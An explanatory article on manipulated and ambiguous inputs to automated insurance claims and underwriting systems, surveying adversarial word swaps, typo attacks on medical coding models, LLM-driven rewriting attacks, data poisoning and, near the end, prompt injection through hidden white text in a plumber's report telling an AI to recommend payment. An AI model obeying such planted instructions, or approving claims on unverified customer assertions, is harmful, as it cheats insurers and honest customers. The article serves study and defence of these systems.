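# Manipulated and ambiguous inputs to automated insurance claims and underwriting systems

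## What do automated claims and underwriting systems decide, and who might try to steer them?

Insurers use computer models to decide whom to cover, what to charge, which claims to pay and which to investigate for fraud. Underwriting is the decision whether to accept an applicant, at what price and on what terms. Claims adjudication is the decision whether a policy covers a claim and how much the insurer owes. Some models only sort the work or prepare a summary for an employee. Others take a case from submission to outcome with no human decision, which is called straight-through processing.

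These models depend on material from other people, most of whom have a stake in the result. A householder describes the water in the kitchen, a plumber writes the report, and a clinic chooses the billing codes. Any of them may try to mislead the model, and an honest person may phrase something in a way that the model misclassifies. Insurers had both problems when clerks read every file, but a clerk could phone to ask questions, and each clerk made somewhat different mistakes. A model repeats the same mistakes across thousands of customers, so anyone who finds one can exploit it again.

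### A water-damage claim, from first notice to payment

Suppose a pipe bursts under a kitchen sink and the householder opens the insurer's app. (The case is an invention, and real insurers arrange the steps in different ways.)

A claim begins with a first notice of loss, the customer's first report that something has happened. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells almost entirely through software, reports in its annual *Form 10-K* that its claims chatbot took 96% of first notices as of the end of 2025. A householder reporting water damage types three or four sentences, and a text classifier, a model that assigns a passage to one category from a fixed list, labels the cause as a burst pipe, slow leak, rain or flood. The householder alone wrote the text behind that label, which affects whether the insurer pays, since many home policies cover a sudden escape of water but exclude a leak that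 went on for months.

Next, an image model estimates the extent of the damage from photographs of swollen cupboards and a stained ceiling. Either the householder or a repairer hoping to get the job took the photographs.

A language model extracts the date, cause and cost from the paperwork, here a plumber's report and a builder's quote. Language models are trained on very large amounts of text and can summarise, answer questions and follow written instructions. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this step for workers' injury claims. The prototype's language model processes medical records, call transcripts, claimants' statements and the notes of adjusters (the insurer's claims staff) one document at a time, then combines the results into one record for the claim. The full design has 36 fields, including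 severity, litigation risk and fraud risk. Two clinicians checked 14 of the fields, not including fraud risk, on synthetic claims and gave each category of field an average accuracy rating of at least 4 out of 5.

The prototype requires a rationale for every field, with evidence from the documents. This is a sensible guard against a model making things up, but it does much less against a slanted document, because the model can correctly cite a slanted sentence. It can also be unclear at this stage who a statement came from, because an adjuster's note counts as the insurer's own record but much of it may repeat what the claimant said on the phone.

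Some language models in claims departments write recommendations instead of filling in fields. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained one on past warranty claims to read a customer's complaint and its cause and recommend a repair to an adjuster. About 80% of the outputs they evaluated nearly matched the repair on record. The paper describes earlier systems that reduced a narrative to keywords or a string of numbers and fed those into an ordinary statistical model.

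The last model in the kitchen claim scores form fields, taking numbers and category labels and returning a single number. It might use the amount claimed, the days since the policy began, the householder's previous claims, the cause label from the text classifier and the damage estimate from the image model. The householder supplied the amount and the insurer supplied the history, but the last two inputs come from earlier models, so a mistake at first notice carries through to the score. If the score is good enough, the insurer pays the claim. Lemonade processed roughly 55% of its claims automatically at the end of 2025, and advertises payment in as little as two seconds.

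### A motor application, from form to price

A car insurance application is shorter, and its assessment relies mostly on the scorer of form fields. The applicant, or a broker on the applicant's behalf, enters an age, an address, a job, a yearly mileage and a record of accidents. If the form has a free-text box for the job, a text classifier may turn the answer into an occupation class. An image model may check photographs of the car for existing damage, and a language model may summarise a broker's covering letter. The applicant or the broker produces every form entry, photograph and letter.

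The scorer then predicts how often such a driver will claim and how much a claim will cost. The product of the two is the core of the price. With 0.08 claims a year at $4,000 each, the expected cost is $320, before expenses and profit. If a lower stated mileage brings the predicted frequency down to 0.06, the expected cost drops to $240. Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023), in *Adversarial AI in Insurance*, point out that an insurer that puts many customers in too low a risk class not only undercharges them but also sets aside too little money for their claims.

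Some inputs are harder for applicants to misrepresent. Driving records and past claims come from databases that the applicant does not control. Telematics data comes from sensors in a device or app that records how someone drives, though the customer still decides who drives while it is on. In *AI for better insurance*, a study by Australia's national science agency for the country's insurance trade body, Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues (2025) expect insurers to use more data from such sources to price more precisely. They also warn that pricing can become precise enough to leave some areas uninsurable, which would give the people living there a stronger motive to misrepresent whatever they can.

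### From a score to an outcome

Insurers set thresholds that turn a score into a decision. Suppose a fraud score *p* is the model's estimate of the chance that a claim is false. Paying the claim without review costs the insurer *p* × *L* on average, where *L* is the amount of the claim. A review costs *c* in staff time. If reviewers always caught the fraud, the insurer would do best to refer the claim to a person whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If each review costs $60, a $3,000 claim goes to a person when its score is above 2%, and a $600 claim when its score is above 10%. Insurers need not use a formula this simple, but it explains why small claims tend to get the lightest checks. An insurer can also set a second, higher threshold above which the software denies claims or sends them to fraud investigators.

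Someone who wants to steer the outcome therefore needs only a small change in the score. Lowering the fraud score of a $600 claim from 11% to 9% is enough to get it paid instead of sent to an employee.

Insurers also choose which decisions the software may make without a human. One company in a survey of US health insurers described a model meant to approve a request or pass it to a human, but never deny it. Lemonade's chatbot hands over claims that exceed its authority or raise a concern. Bratanova and colleagues describe systems that approve or reject claims against preset criteria. If the software misreads an honest customer's awkward wording, the customer faces a delay under an approve-or-refer system but may lose the whole claim under one that can deny. Someone trying to manipulate an approve-or-refer system would aim to avoid human review.

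Straight-through processing removes the person who might notice that the ceiling in the photograph belongs to a different room from the one the claimant described, or who might call the plumber. It also removes the pause before payment. An insurer can restore that pause with an approval gate, which stops the software until a person authorises the action, but the gate's effectiveness depends on how well that person reviews the claim.

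### How much insurers automate

The most detailed public numbers cover US health insurance and come from *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators work together. Sixteen states sent out the survey on October 31, 2024, with answers due by January 22, 2025. Of the 93 companies that answered, 84% were using AI or machine learning somewhere in the business.

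The published percentages for individual tasks disagree. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), cites the survey for 37% of insurers using AI in prior authorization (the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it) and 44% in claims adjudication. The regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives 29% and 62%. The raw counts match the Stanford percentages only if companies that expected to start within a year are counted as users. They match the regulators' percentages if companies with no plans for the task are left out of the total.

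| Task | In production, of all 93 insurers | With plans for the next year added (Mello and colleagues) | In production, of insurers with any use or plans (Humphreys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 (19%) | 34 (37%) | 29% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 (33%) | 41 (44%) | 62% |
| Utilization management | 42 (45%) | 52 (56%) | 70% |

Utilization management is the broader process of checking whether care is necessary. About a third of these insurers were using AI in claims adjudication in the winter of 2024–25, and about a fifth were using it in prior authorization. These counts are rough because companies could select more than one stage for each task. In addition, 29 companies reported AI in production for reviewing prior authorizations in a separate question on individual policies, more than the 18 in the overall count. The answers are also nearly two years old, and use has probably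 grown.

Health insurers more often use or consider AI to approve prior authorizations than to deny them. Among the 76 companies that sell individual policies, Humphreys counts 52 that were using, planning or exploring AI for approvals and nine for denials. Twenty-nine were using, planning or exploring it to make automatic decisions on claims that look free of fraud. No company had an AI model in production for calculating health insurance rates.

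Full automation appeared rare when NAIC asked companies what share of their models ran with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero, 21 answered 5%, and two answered 75%. But the question was about the share of models, and a single model can settle most of a company's claims. One respondent asked, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The published figures do not resolve this ambiguity.

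There is less data on other kinds of insurance. In testimony for the New York State Assembly, NAIC put adoption or planned adoption at about 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. These rates are not quite comparable because the health and life surveys, unlike the car and home surveys, counted the standard regression formulas that actuaries have used for decades. In Europe, EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 companies in 25 countries and found nearly two-thirds using generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. A further 23% plan to adopt it within three years, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Of the uses that companies reported to EIOPA, 64% were internal tools, including tools that extract data from invoices and medical reports, documents like the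 plumber's report in the kitchen claim.

### Three wrong outcomes, and who gains from them

An unwarranted approval is a payment, acceptance or price that the true facts and the rules do not support. An unwarranted denial is a refusal or reduction that the facts and rules do not support. Evasion means avoiding a check, such as a fraud flag, a referral to a human or a higher premium. It often leads to an unwarranted approval, but it can also happen alone, as when a valid claim misses a referral it should have had.

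| Who | What they supply | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Accounts, photographs, amounts | Unwarranted approval; evasion of fraud checks |
| Applicants | Answers on the form | Acceptance, or a price below the true risk |
| Medical providers | Notes, diagnoses, billing codes | Approval of treatment; payment at a higher rate |
| Repairers | Estimates, photographs, invoices | Approval of larger jobs |
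| Brokers | Applications for their clients | Acceptance, and with it a commission |
| Opposing parties in liability claims | Their own version of the accident | A finding of fault against the other side, and so a payment to them or a denial to their opponent |
| Insurers | Rules, thresholds, training data | Unwarranted denial, which saves the payment |

Discussions of fraud focus mostly on claimants. Lemonade asks customers to name a charity for the company to support because it believes people are less likely to exaggerate a claim when a cause they care about might receive less money as a result.

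Medical providers are a more organised party, and they have software too. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, from the health policy research group KFF, describes hospitals and clinicians using generative AI to write up patient visits and prepare claims. One company's model may therefore draft the text that another company's model evaluates. *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, from Becker's, reports insurers' complaints that such tools could encourage overcoding, which means billing for more than the care justifies. Insurers pay the bills, so their complaint needs some discounting. CAQH (2025), which tracks administration in US health care, found AI in use at nearly 60% of medical plans, compared with 25% of providers.

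Insurers may also try to steer these systems, because an unwarranted denial saves them money. They don't need to tamper with inputs, since they set the thresholds and choose the training data. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, link reports of blanket denials made with AI assistance to class actions and congressional investigations. Mello and colleagues describe a less visible route, in which a model is trained on an insurer's past denials as if they were correct and then repeats them. They cite a study of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public scheme for older people, in which nearly 82% of appeals against refused prior authorizations succeeded. People appeal only a small fraction of denials, presumably the stronger cases, so the figure does not mean that 82% of all denials were wrong,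 but it does suggest that past decisions are poor training data. Mello and colleagues also note that insurers have good reasons to want quick and accurate approvals, so their incentives are mixed.

### Five acts that can look alike

The kitchen claim can go wrong, or oddly right, in five ways that deserve separate treatment.

One householder honestly writes that water "had been coming through for a while", meaning about an hour, and the classifier files the claim under slow leaks. Another, who has read the policy, truthfully writes that the pipe "burst suddenly on Tuesday evening", choosing "suddenly" because the policy uses the word "sudden". Choosing favourable true wording is lawful, and any competent lawyer would recommend it. Clinics do the same when they describe a patient's condition in the terms of the insurer's criteria.

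A third householder has learned that claims under $1,000 go through without photographs, so leaves a ruined rug off the list to bring the total to $980. This is gaming a known rule, because the householder avoids a check, even though everything on the list is true and the insurer pays less than it owes.

A false statement is different because it would deceive a human adjuster as readily as a model. For example, a householder might report that a pipe burst on Tuesday when it had been dripping since spring. The law of misrepresentation existed long before claims and underwriting software. Finally, someone may aim an input at the model rather than at a human reader, for example by hiding white text on the white background of a plumber's report, or by adding a faint pattern to a photograph to shift the damage estimate, so that an employee who opens the file sees nothing unusual.

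Most of these inputs can be sorted by asking whether the statement is true and whether the input would affect a human reader as it affects the system. The categories overlap, since a hidden line can also contain a lie, and a single false figure could make the householder with the rug guilty of fraud. But they call for different remedies. If two truthful accounts of the same burst pipe get different decisions, the fault lies with the model, and an insurer that treats the more successful wording as suspicious will end up punishing people for writing clearly. Researchers look for this fault with counterfactual pairs, two cases that differ in one chosen respect, to test whether the decision changes only when it should.

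### Names for the attacks

In security research, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model err, without changing the input's correct label. Luciano and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known picture of a panda. An image model labelled it a panda with 57.7% confidence, then a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for the eye to notice. They also report that, in a companion study of health insurance, a small change to an X-ray image made a model classify a benign tumour as malignant, which would have entitled the patient to a larger payment.

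In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which small change will move the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Anyone who fills in an online quote form five times with different mileages is running a crude black-box attack. Underwriting is easier to probe this way than claims, because a quote is free and instant, while each claim needs a real or faked loss.

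Poisoning corrupts a model's training data rather than the input it is evaluating. For instance, if an insurer unknowingly pays a fraud ring's false claims, those claims could enter the next round of training as examples of honest ones.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in the data a language model reads to try to change what the model does. The text may tell the model what to do or conclude (instruction injection) or add hidden facts or keywords without giving an order (data injection). The usual measure for all of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted.

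In January 2023, Luciano and colleagues considered insurers' text applications "quite sheltered, for the time being", because a human reader will usually notice when a changed word alters the meaning, whereas a changed pixel can be invisible. This makes it harder to turn a claimant's statement into an adversarial example, but it does little to prevent prompt injection, where the added text can be hidden from human readers.

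## How can a change of wording flip a text classifier's decision?

To label a description, a text classifier first turns the words into numbers. In the simplest kind of classifier, each word or phrase has a weight, which is positive if the phrase appeared mostly in past burst-pipe claims and negative if the phrase appeared mostly in slow-leak claims. The classifier adds up the weights to get *z*, the log-odds of "burst pipe". If *p* is the probability of "burst pipe", *z* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The probability is 50% when *z* is zero, and the classifier labels the claim "burst pipe" when *z* is above zero.

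In an invented example, a pipe bursts at breakfast and the householder finds the water at noon. Two descriptions of the pipe are both true:

| | "had been leaking since breakfast" | "burst at breakfast" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the rest of the description | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Weight of the phrase | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Log-odds of "burst pipe" | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Probability of "burst pipe" | 0.35 | 0.65 |
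| Label | Slow leak | Burst pipe |

The second wording changes the stated cause of the damage from one that many home policies exclude to one they cover. A human adjuster might also hesitate over the first wording, but could ask how long the leak lasted.

The same swap would not change the label of a claim far from the boundary. If the log-odds started at −3 (a probability of 5%), the swap would raise them to −1.8 (14%), and the label would still be "slow leak". Wording attacks therefore work best on borderline claims, where a reviewer would also find it hardest to say that the model was wrong.

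Most published attacks target neural networks, especially BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers adapt to a particular task with labelled examples. BERT still ends by converting a total into a probability, so a change of wording can still move an input across the decision boundary. But it has no fixed weight for each word. The effect of "since" depends on the words around it, so an attacker has to measure the effect of a phrase instead of looking it up in a list of weights.

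### Searching for the smallest edit

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's goal formally. For a classifier *f* and a text *s* that it labels correctly, an adversarial example is another text *s′* such that *f*(*s′*) ≠ *f*(*s*) and sim(*s*, *s′*) ≥ *t*, where sim measures similarity and *t* is a minimum that the attacker sets. Attackers usually look for the smallest edit that meets both conditions, since each extra change could alter the meaning.

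Luciano and colleagues point out that text is discrete, so no word differs from "leak" by 1%. Attackers therefore try replacements, usually one word at a time.

TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), first ranks the words in a text by how much they affect the classifier's label. It does this by removing each word in turn and recording how much the classifier's confidence changes. It ignores small grammatical words such as "the", since changing them tends to ruin the sentence.

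For each important word, TextFooler then collects up to 50 candidate replacements from a word-vector space, a kind of map that places words with similar uses close together. Ordinary word vectors put "hot" near "cold" because people use them in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses vectors that researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. It also discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.

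Finally, TextFooler checks whether each edit preserves the text's meaning. A second model converts the whole original text and the whole edited text into vectors, and TextFooler rejects the edit if the cosine of the angle between them is below 0.878. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. If any remaining edit flips the label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the edit that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word.

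Another word-level attack takes its candidate replacements from WordNet, a thesaurus-like database. BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to predict which words would fit in the original word's place, but those words may not mean the same thing. For example, "leaking" fits in "The pipe had been ___", but so do "replaced" and "painted".

Character-level attacks misspell the important words instead. People easily understand "recieved", but BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments, and a misspelling can produce fragments that were rare in its training data. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested both kinds of attack on four BERT-type models trained on medical and scientific text. Across five tasks, including classifying sentences from abstracts and comparing clinical statements, misspellings lowered the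 models' scores by an average of 21 percentage points and word swaps by 18.9.

### When the attacker sees only the outputs

A white-box attacker can avoid much of the trial and error by using the model's gradients, which show how its error would change if each input changed slightly. The gradients identify the most influential words, so the attacker doesn't have to delete words one by one to find them.

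A black-box attacker has to submit altered texts and compare the results. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, counted the submissions needed to attack one-sentence film reviews. TextFooler's method needed an average of 77 per review and succeeded 91% of the time. A genetic algorithm, which creates new variants from the most successful earlier ones, succeeded 95% of the time but needed an average of more than 3,200 submissions per review.

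Keeping a model's internals secret may offer less protection than one would expect. Moradi and Samwald tested the TextBugger attack in a white-box version, which uses those internals, and a black-box version, which doesn't. Averaged over all their models and tasks, the white-box version did about 1.5 points more damage than the black-box version with word swaps and about 1.5 points less with misspellings.

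The black-box versions of TextFooler and TextBugger need the model's confidence score after every attempt. A claimant sees only a payment, a refusal or a request for more information, and could hardly submit the same burst-pipe claim 77 times. But a clinic that sends an insurer thousands of claims a year can compare the wordings that went through with those that didn't. An attacker could also look for wordings that fool a substitute model and hope they fool the insurer's model too.

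### Typos in hospital discharge summaries

The study closest to an insurance payment is about medical coding. US hospitals bill insurers using standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which human coders assign after reading the summary a doctor writes when a patient goes home. Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, attacked a model that assigns these codes automatically. ICD-9 is an edition of the International Classification of Diseases with about 13,000 codes, and they kept only the 50 most common in their data.

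The summaries came from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Raja and Tuwani trained a model on 8,067 summaries and attacked it on 1,725 others. The model was a convolutional neural network, an older design that looks for patterns in short runs of words. They measured top-five precision, the share of the model's five most confident codes that the human coders had also assigned. It was 0.62 before the attack, or about three correct codes out of five.

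The software used the gradients to choose an influential word, then generated every possible typo of four kinds: an extra letter, a missing letter, two letters swapped, or a letter replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard. It kept whichever typo lowered the precision most and moved on to another word. For comparison, Raja and Tuwani repeated the attack on words chosen at random.

| Top-five precision | No typos | 10 words misspelt | 20 words misspelt | 30 words misspelt |
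|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by gradient | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 0.377 |
| Words chosen at random | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.567 |

The average summary had about 1,400 words, so 30 typos affected less than 3% of the text. With those typos, fewer than two out of five of the model's codes were correct.

The typos worked partly because of how Raja and Tuwani prepared the text. They replaced every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training summaries with a single placeholder for unknown words. A misspelt "tracheostomy" will usually become that placeholder, so the typo removes the word from the model's input, although a nurse could still read it. In one summary, typos in words such as "tracheostomy" and "pneumothorax" cut precision from 0.8 to 0.2, and the codes for ventilation and catheters dropped out of the top five.

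Thirty typos in randomly chosen words did little damage, which is reassuring about honest mistakes. Careless typing probably does even less, because the software tried every possible typo of each chosen word and kept the most damaging one.

This result falls well short of showing that typos can produce a fraudulent payment. The attacker needed the model's gradients, which a hospital would have for its own software but not for an insurer's. The study measured coding accuracy, not payments. The attack used any typo that removed correct codes, whatever they were worth, and a hospital that loses its ventilation code will probably be paid less. Someone trying to upcode, meaning to bill for costlier care than the patient received, would have to make the model assign a particular wrong code, which Raja and Tuwani didn't test. In a few summaries the typos improved the coding, in one case from 0.2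 to 0.8. The network was also an old design with a crude way of handling unknown words, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

Raja and Tuwani left out rare codes partly because they would have been too easy to attack. A model that has seen few examples of a code tends to rely on a few keywords, which an attacker can add or delete. *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification* tests a similar shortcut on long clinical texts by adding category names to a document or editing them wherever they appear.

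### Where the concern about insurance came from

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers at Harvard and MIT raised the possibility of such attacks on health insurers. In the first, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues altered eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, and reduced the accuracy of three diagnostic models to zero in white-box attacks. They ran no experiments on text or billing codes, and suggested only by analogy that someone could choose words or codes that are "individually truthful" but together produce an unusually high payment.

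The better-known examples appeared a year later in *Science*, where *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) illustrated four ways to mislead a medical model. One is a change of wording. A model rates a patient's risk of opioid abuse as high when the record mentions "back pain" and "chronic alcohol abuse", but as low after someone changes the terms to "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol dependence". The model is hypothetical, so the example is not an experimental result. The swap also changes the record's meaning. Lumbago is a medical word for lower back pain, but the coding manuals of the time treated alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence as separate diagnoses, with dependence the more serious.

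The other example involves billing codes and has a firmer basis. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended coding the syndrome's component conditions, such as high blood pressure, separately. The codes are accurate in both versions. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues placed this practice in a grey zone between fraud and good practice. The advice is evidence that providers already adjust true descriptions to get past an insurer's rules, but people devised this change without search software.

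They described possible motives other than greed. A doctor who is sure a patient needs a strong painkiller, but expects the insurer's model to reject it, might type whatever phrases would get it approved. They had found no advanced adversarial attacks in real health care, and a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center likewise stated that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research.

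### Do the altered texts still mean the same thing?

These attacks reveal an error in the classifier only if the correct label stays the same after the edit. If an edit turns a burst pipe into a slow leak, the classifier should change its answer. Critics argue that most of the published attacks reported as successful change the correct label in this way.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* reported that human readers had found TextFooler's texts grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. Morris and colleagues doubted the survey questions used in such work, because almost anyone will call two long passages that differ by three words "similar", even if one of those words reverses the point. They instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack,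 averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Across the two attacks, 38% of the edits added grammatical errors. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds until readers agreed on average that the altered text kept its meaning, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.

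Hauser and colleagues reached an even harsher verdict, estimating that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning of the text. They paid people to rate individual word swaps from four attacks on a seven-point scale. Even for TextFooler, which did best, readers gave only 24% of swaps in context a score above "somewhat agree" when asked whether the meaning was preserved. Most attacks change several words, and a single bad swap spoils the text. If each swap is acceptable with probability *q*, then all *i* swaps in a text are acceptable with probability *q*^*i*. With *q* at 0.24, that is about 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. The overall estimate averages over the number of words each attack actually changed. It treats the swaps as independent, which they aren't, although Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes it generous to the attacks.

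Medical text has the same problem. Moradi and Samwald present changing "acute" to "severe" in a sentence about a heart attack as an edit that keeps the meaning. But to a doctor, "acute" describes how suddenly a condition begins, while "severe" describes how bad it is. That difference would matter to an insurer whose policy covers sudden events but not gradual ones.

The reported success rates for word swaps therefore greatly overstate how often they produce true adversarial examples. Later studies that reuse the same attacks have the same weakness. For example, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler succeeded against BERT about two-thirds of the time, while another attack, A2T, succeeded between 19% and 33% of the time against the same classifiers.

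But some attacks still succeed in the critics' own tests. One edit that passed the stricter test of Morris and colleagues changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", and BERT's classification of the review changed from negative to positive. A success rate of 5% to 15% is high for an insurer with a hundred thousand claims if many claimants have the means and motive to try.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same meaning. Hauser and colleagues required every single swap to preserve it, while the definition of an adversarial example only requires that the correct label stays the same. *Double Perturbation* (2021), another study of synonym swaps, came closer to this looser standard by having annotators judge the sentiment of texts before and after a swap. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original texts, and for 71% of the altered texts that the researchers had built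 to be vulnerable. Sentiment is a lenient test, though, because a clumsy sentence can still be clearly positive, whereas one word can decide whether an insurance claim is covered.

A more important reply for insurance is that an attacker who can't succeed with a tiny edit can make a larger one or start from a different input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. A claimant reporting a burst pipe has even more freedom, because the insurer never sees a first draft that the final text has to resemble. The text only has to be true, and there are many more true accounts of the burst pipe than there are one-word edits of any particular account. Word-swap experiments cover only a small part of that range, and do so poorly.

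Whether a person reads the text also matters. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing text attacks are impractical where humans are involved. In straight-through processing, no person reviews the text, so an odd phrase such as "sappy motorbike" could go unnoticed.

### Large language models resist simple edits but not adaptive rewriting

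Large language models can classify text without training for the specific task, and they are much harder to fool with typos and synonyms. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An attack that used fixed types of edit, such as typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases, succeeded in at most about 1% of attempts.

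Language models can also run the attack. One model explains why the classifier probably chose its label, a second turns that explanation into instructions for a rewrite, and a third carries them out. A fourth scores how similar the new text is to the old. If the label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, the models try again, up to eight times. The attacker needs to see only the label, not the confidence score. This method succeeded in 47% to 97% of attempts against GPT-4o and 61% to 100% against Llama-3-70B, depending on the task. It cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o. A simpler version that gives one model the first three jobs cost 1.5 cents per text and succeeded in 25% to 92% of attempts against GPT-4o.

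The attacker didn't need to know which model the classifier used. When GPT-4o wrote the attacks and Llama-3-70B was the target, between 48% and 93% succeeded.

Sultana and colleagues found that the rewritten hate speech was often less aggressive, that spam messages had often lost their links and phone numbers, and that some of the fake news contained newly invented scenarios. In many of these cases, the classifier's new answer may have been correct. The models that checked similarity had accepted these changes, so a similarity score from a language model is not strong evidence that two texts mean the same thing. The equivalent in a claim would be to rewrite a description of a months-long drip so that it no longer mentioned the months. That would mislead a human adjuster too, so it would be concealment rather than an adversarial example.

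Both target models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Claimants can use the stronger models too, and Sultana and colleagues expect the attack to work better when a better model does the rewriting.

One experiment on newer models avoids the dispute over meaning by using two mathematically equivalent wordings. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, described 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights to seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One version gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and the other gave the chance of not getting it, 40%. The models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". Changing the wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 22% to 63%.

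Only 0.63% of cases flipped between yes and no. In every other case where the answer changed, one of the two answers was "uncertain". Most often, the model was uncertain when it read about the chance of success and advised against the action when it read about the chance of failure. The test covered advice rather than insurance decisions, and nobody was trying to manipulate the models. If a claims system referred "uncertain" cases to an employee, the same pattern would mean that a change of wording seldom turns a denial into an approval but quite often affects whether a person reviews the case. This would matter significantly to someone who wants to avoid review or an honest customer who needs it.

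### Tests on insurance claims

No published study appears to have reworded real claim narratives while keeping the facts the same and measured how often a claims model changed its decision. Two benchmarks from late 2026 come close in different ways.

*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tests language models that approve or deny requests, including insurance claims. Each model receives numbered criteria, a sheet of verified facts, and a customer's note that the prompt labels as unverified. Only the note varies between versions of a case. The customer either asserts the missing fact that would justify approval, argues from the verified facts alone, or says that a supervisor has already agreed. An approval that relies on the note breaks the rules. According to the paper's full title, reviewers "can favor unverified claims sent separately". This weakness in how models treat evidence should worry insurers,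 but only the version in which the customer argues from verified facts is close to a pure change of wording, because the other two add new assertions.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) measures how well six language models adjudicate claims when no one is attacking them. The models correctly decided whether to pay 74% to 80% of the time, and got both the decision and the amount right 48% to 73% of the time. Medical claims were the hardest for every model, with 65% to 74% of payment decisions correct. The models also became less reliable when the researchers changed the facts of a case. The benchmark covers cases where a model keeps its decision even though the facts have changed, but not cases where a model changes its decision when only the wording has changed. Its error rates still suggest that a patient attacker could find plenty of mistakes, since 20% to 26% of payment decisions were wrong without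 any attack.

Studies that build claims systems have not filled the gap. Lieberthal and colleagues list adversarial scenarios among the topics that future benchmarks should cover. Mo and colleagues did not test deliberate rewording, though they worked with real warranty claims full of misspellings, abbreviations, informal expressions and inconsistent styles. A claims model trained on text this messy could be harder to fool than the film-review classifiers in most attack studies, because it has already learned from thousands of typos. Messy text also helps an attacker, because an oddly worded sentence that would stand out in a newspaper looks normal in a claims file.

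## What happens when a submitted document contains hidden instructions or keywords?

Hidden text can give an AI model instructions without describing the loss, whereas a householder who rewords an account of a burst pipe is still describing the pipe. For example, a line of white type on the white page of the plumber's report could instruct any AI model to recommend payment, and the insurer's language model may receive that line along with the rest of the report.

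### Why a model can take a document for an instruction

Ordinary claims software separates its rules, which are program code, from the claim, which is data. A plumber can type anything into the "cause of damage" box, and the program stores it as text. Programmers learned to enforce this separation after years in which attackers typed database commands into web forms.

Language models have no equivalent boundary. The insurer's software sends the model text called a prompt, which might contain a task, such as summarising a report and judging whether the policy covers the damage, followed by the policy terms and the report itself. The model breaks all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token from everything before it until it has written an answer. The insurer's task and the plumber's report influence that prediction through the same calculation.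 *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes instructions and outside text as arriving in "one context stream", with no reliable wall that makes the outside text count only as data.

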